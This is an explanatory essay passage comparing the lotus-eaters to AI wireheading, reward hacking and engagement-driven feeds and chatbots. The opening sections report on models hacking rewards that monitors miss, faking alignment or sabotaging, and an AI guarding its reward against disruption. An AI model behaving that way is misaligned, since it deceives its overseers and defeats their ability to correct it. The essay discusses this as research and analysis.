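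Newer work deals mostly with reward hacking in the broad sense, which is now common in large models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites developers' own reports that recent frontier models do it. In its experiments, penalties stopped the hacks that a monitor caught, but the models still learned the ones it missed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to sabotage or to fake agreement with their trainers' aims. If so, there is no firm line between exploiting a reward and acquiring new goals, and a habit of taking the easy reward could change what a system does elsewhere, which would make reward hacking more like eating the lotus.

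### Which agent would refuse?

Suppose someone tells two agents exactly what the lotus does before offering it to them. The first judges every plan by what it wants now. It predicts that if it eats, it will stay on the island and never reach Ithaca. It wants to reach Ithaca, so it refuses. It also predicts that it would be quite satisfied on the island, but this doesn't affect its choice unless it already wants satisfaction.

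The second agent adds up the reward it expects from any source. It doesn't count losing interest in Ithaca as a loss if the lotus gives more reward. With the sailor's ratings of 10 for home and 8 for the island after eating, it would sail if the voyage were safe, and eat if its chance of reaching home fell below four in five.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, draw this contrast for AI between an agent that seeks only to maximize expected reward, and so may hijack its own reward function, and a future design that values states of the world. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, discusses Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", an imagined device that lets an agent alter what it observes, including its reward. Ring and Orseau showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use it. Hibbard's alternative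 is an agent that values the state of the world as inferred from its model, so it gains nothing from making its observations look better than the world is.

This protection works only if the agent knows what it is being offered. Nobody warned the scouts, and even an agent devoted to Ithaca would eat a strange fruit that looked like ordinary food. The protection also ends once the agent has tasted the fruit. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, a blog post, points out that a person who doesn't want to be wireheaded now might, after being forced into it, want even more strongly for it to continue. An agent that guards its present goals will guard the new ones just as firmly, which is why the scouts wept when Odysseus dragged them back to the ships.

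| Case | Where the lotus fits | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Rat with an electrode | A craving crowds out everything else | Pressing fades when the current stops, and no older goal is known to have gone |
| AI that controls its reward signal | Reward comes without the work | It may never have had the designers' goal to lose |
| AI that exploits a badly specified task | It circles and never finishes the course | It is still doing what its reward asked for |
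| AI whose goals change in training | The wish itself changes, and it may resist being changed back | It needs no pleasure or craving |

The lotus is a poor guide to how a very capable wireheaded AI would behave. Homer's three lotus-eaters weep, but Odysseus can tie them up because they wanted only to be left alone with the fruit and had made no plans to keep it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Conversation, suggests that an AI in control of its own reward might put all its abilities into "reducing the risk of future disruption" to that reward.

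## Do feeds and chatbots built for engagement work like the lotus?

Some people use the word "lotus" for things much milder than an electrode in the brain. A writer on an online forum had gone back to learning French on Duolingo, a language app, and found that it now awarded achievements. The writer earned the first of three stars for about five lessons without a mistake. The second star took twenty perfect lessons in a row, and the writer immediately wanted it. One way to get it was to redo old lessons and look up any uncertain words online, which teaches little French.

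The writer called the achievements a lotus because they replaced the wish to learn French with a wish for stars. The writer also warns that whoever built the achievements probably had different incentives from the learner, whereas nobody designed Homer's lotus. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, report that Duolingo's creator, Luis von Ahn, acknowledges a trade-off between teaching users and keeping them. He thinks learning has to be as addictive as social media because a learner's phone is full of other apps.

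That is a fair defence if the rewards keep people studying French, and for some they do. The rewards affect people differently, whereas Homer's fruit has the same effect on everyone who eats it. One reader of the post ignored every incentive except the "streak", a count of consecutive days of use, and after a year had got further than most people they knew. The writer's mother was a keen Duolingo user who didn't care about achievements. The writer first switched to French radio, but went back to the app more than a year later and found a way to make the achievements help.

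### Who gets to call it a lotus?

The writer had borrowed the word "lotus" from someone who used it for things that take people out of the plot of their own lives. Another post on the forum, by a pseudonymous author, develops this idea and argues that what counts as a lotus depends on what kind of story you think you are in. For example, running after someone in the rain is a distraction in a story about saving the world but central to the plot of a romance.

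One reader worried that because the lotus is an overwhelming drug, applying its name to a love affair or a week off makes ordinary life sound like addiction. The reader wanted to keep the word for things that seem to meet a need but don't, and that reduce a person's interest in everything else. The worry was realistic, because another reader, already exhausted, had taken the post as a call to work for twenty more years before resting. The author replied that nobody should accuse someone else of lotus-eating, since the accuser would have to know what that person's life is about and how much rest they need. But the author also thought that readers bear some responsibility for not driving themselves too hard.

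If only the eater can identify a lotus, a critic of social media has to ask people whether their feed is one, because the critic can't tell from how long they scroll.

A reader of the Duolingo post raised a different objection, saying they didn't see themselves as a productive person led astray by Facebook. They had strong urges to do things like contact exes to annoy them, and Facebook made that easy. They had deleted their account because some of these wants hurt other people, but insisted that the wants were the reader's own. The writer of the post later partly accepted this view, deciding that the post's warnings about hijacked minds were overdone and that culture constantly shapes what people want.

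The objection seems right in many cases. An app that makes it easier to act on an old urge hasn't changed what its user wants, so it has done less than the lotus. But people can want help resisting a desire that is their own, as this reader's decision to quit suggests.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. On social media, it typically predicts how a user will react to each available post, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet, retweeting it, and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

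Suppose a system predicts that a user will watch nine minutes of a video of strangers arguing in a car park, or four minutes of one on fixing a bicycle brake. There is a 20% chance that the user would be glad the next day to have watched the argument, and an 80% chance for the brake video. The argument ranks first by watch time but second by later approval. A system that has recorded only watch time can't produce the approval ranking. And when the user watches the argument, the system gets more evidence that this user likes arguments.

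Engagement optimization therefore depends on an assumption that economists call revealed preference, that people's choices show what they want.

### A host with a bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses potato chips as its example where the forum writers use the lotus. A guest at a party eats nearly the whole bowl, and the host wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will move the bowl. The host wants the guest to be happy, but can't tell from the nearly empty bowl what would help.

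Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. The time an item takes would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts faster. Each item has a probability *p* of appealing to it, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

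On average the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self carries the user through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which costs *W*. So the net benefit of a visit is (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *Wp*/(1 − *p*). If *W* is 1, *v* is 1.5 and *q* is 0.9, the user wants ten items and gains 5 from them, and the rest depends on *p*:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Items per visit | Net benefit |
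|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 19) | 0 (a visit would cost 4) |

The last row has zeros because the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it can foresee how a visit would go. If a platform made its content steadily more gripping, visits would get longer until the user deleted the account. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and point out that people who announce they are quitting are often the heaviest users.

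Visits can also get longer because the content improves. If *p* is 0.5 and better content makes the user want thirteen items instead of ten, a visit again lasts fourteen items, but it is now worth 5.5 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart by counting items. The model also assumes that the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the problem it describes can arise without greed, though greed could make it worse.

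The paper openly assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The reader with the annoyed exes might ask why. The assumption also limits the comparison with Homer, because the reflective self in the model never changes its mind about what is worth doing. It wants to leave and the user stays anyway, which is Aristotle's *akrasia*, whereas Homer's scouts no longer want to leave at all.

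### Recommending the second most tempting thing

Anwar and colleagues also distinguish enrichment, which is what is good for a user, from temptation, which is what draws the user in. One of them ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. He or she finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, where the film was no more tempting but there was less else to do.

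In their model, a user picks whichever option has the highest weighted sum of enrichment and temptation, counting things to do off the platform. Take a user who gives enrichment a weight of a quarter and temptation three quarters, and who might otherwise gamble online. The options are examples from the paper, with invented scores:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
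| Informational video on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Pop science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If the platform recommends only the informational video, the user leaves to gamble and gets an enrichment of 0. Recommending only the cat video keeps the user on the platform and gives an enrichment of 2. The pop science show is the best recommendation, because it is just tempting enough to keep the user from gambling and gives an enrichment of 5. But if the platform also recommends the cat video, the user picks that instead and gets only 2. In a standard model, an extra recommendation does no harm, since the user can ignore it.

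The right recommendation also depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. For a student with an exam in the morning, it may be best to recommend something dull or nothing at all.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment after accounting for the user's likely alternatives. They tested it on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items, and it did better than four simpler recommenders, even when it had to estimate users' tastes from past behaviour. When the platform's content was better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment alone because it kept the simulated users away from something worse. A further test used real film ratings but simulated the clicks. None of the tests observed real people choosing between a film and an alternative such as a gambling site. A company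 that used the method would also have to find out how much its users would benefit from spending their time elsewhere, and sometimes direct them away from its own platform.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

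The comparison with recent tweets matters because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Users' own choices also complicated earlier claims that YouTube's recommendations drew people into extremism. Later studies found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

The tweets Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17, which is a small effect but comes from only ten tweets. Readers reported feeling happier, as the researchers had expected, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, which was the opposite of what they had expected.

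Survey participants did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked for them. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking than without it. At least for politics, that looks like wanting without much liking, although the survey measured opinions about tweets, not pleasure.

The study gives less support to the idea that a feed changes people's goals, because it looked at each timeline at a single moment and didn't track anyone's plans over time. Survey answers can also be biased, since people may report what they think they ought to want. When Milli and colleagues built a timeline from the tweets users said they valued most, it contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

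### How a chatbot differs from a feed

A feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes what the user reads next. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that their party host would have to be able to bioengineer chips to match what a platform does with its vast supply of content. A chatbot tuned to maximize return visits would be even closer to that host, because it could adjust every sentence to one person, whereas Homer's fruit is the same for everyone.

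The pauses in a conversation with a chatbot should also protect people. On a feed with autoplay, the next video starts unless the user acts, but a chat stops until the user types something, which gives them a chance to reflect and leave after every reply. A chatbot that ends each answer with a question or a tempting offer would weaken that protection.

Asking users to rate the replies might not solve the problem, because a user can click a thumbs-up before finding out whether the advice was any good. Anwar and colleagues allow for this in their model, where temptation can affect people's ratings, though less strongly than their choices. Their point about alternatives also applies here, since an hour with an AI companion could be a gain for someone who would otherwise have done nothing but a loss for someone who would have called a friend.

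This argument is an analogy from feeds, and it applies only to chatbots that companies tune to increase use. Rahim Hirji compares AI tools to Calypso in Nolan's film. She is a better comparison for a chatbot than Homer's island is, because she attends to one man and responds to his troubles.

### Regret, and what to do about it

Many people who use feeds wish they used them less, which is the clearest difference between a feed and the lotus. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, cite a finding that about 40% of teenagers wish they spent less time on devices and social media. Like Odysseus at the mast and unlike the scouts, some delete apps or hide them in folders, and some give their passwords to friends who will lock them out.

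People who don't regret using an app may simply enjoy it, or they may have lost interest in what they used to do instead. The second case most resembles the lotus. Researchers can't tell the two apart by asking only about regret. They would also need to know what people wanted before they started using the app.

Chen and colleagues also posed as teenage users in Europe on 17 of the largest online platforms and recorded 583 instances of designs that prolong use. They sorted the designs into four strategies, which they call enticing, pressuring, lulling and trapping. The honey-sweet lotus is enticing, and its effect somewhat resembles lulling, their term for mindless continuation. But the Lotus-Eaters don't pressure anyone, and trapping is closer to what the Cyclops does when he blocks the door of his cave with a boulder. The study didn't measure how much time each design adds.

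For people who regret their use, a limit they choose themselves has an advantage over a ban because it follows their own judgment and they can set it where they like. Most of them presumably want to use the app less rather than quit. Kleinberg and colleagues also think a wise host would not get rid of the chips entirely. A ban also restricts people who are content with their use, treating them as Odysseus treated the scouts, so it needs some other justification, such as harm to third parties or the users' age. Chen and colleagues note that teenagers have less impulse control than adults.

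Self-imposed limits often fail, though. The same paper reports that teenagers who try them still struggle to change their habits, while companies keep testing which version of a design holds people longest. Someone who leaves alone may also lose touch with the friends who stay, so a group might welcome a shared rule that none of its members would follow on their own.

Limits are probably easiest to keep before the first taste. In *The first hard choice*, drmaciver uses the lotus as a metaphor for addiction and wonders why Odysseus didn't take a fruit aboard and eat it once he was safely at sea. The essay suggests he may have known that he would turn back for more. drmaciver admits to being hooked on Twitter and coffee, but doesn't play clicker games, in which players click repeatedly to collect rewards.

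Regulators could also restrict designs such as autoplay without restricting content. In the worked example above, reducing the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self from 0.8 to 0.5 shortens a visit from fourteen items to eleven and raises its benefit from 1 to 4. The user keeps the app and regains some control over when to stop. This helps only if the user's reflective self still wants to do something else.
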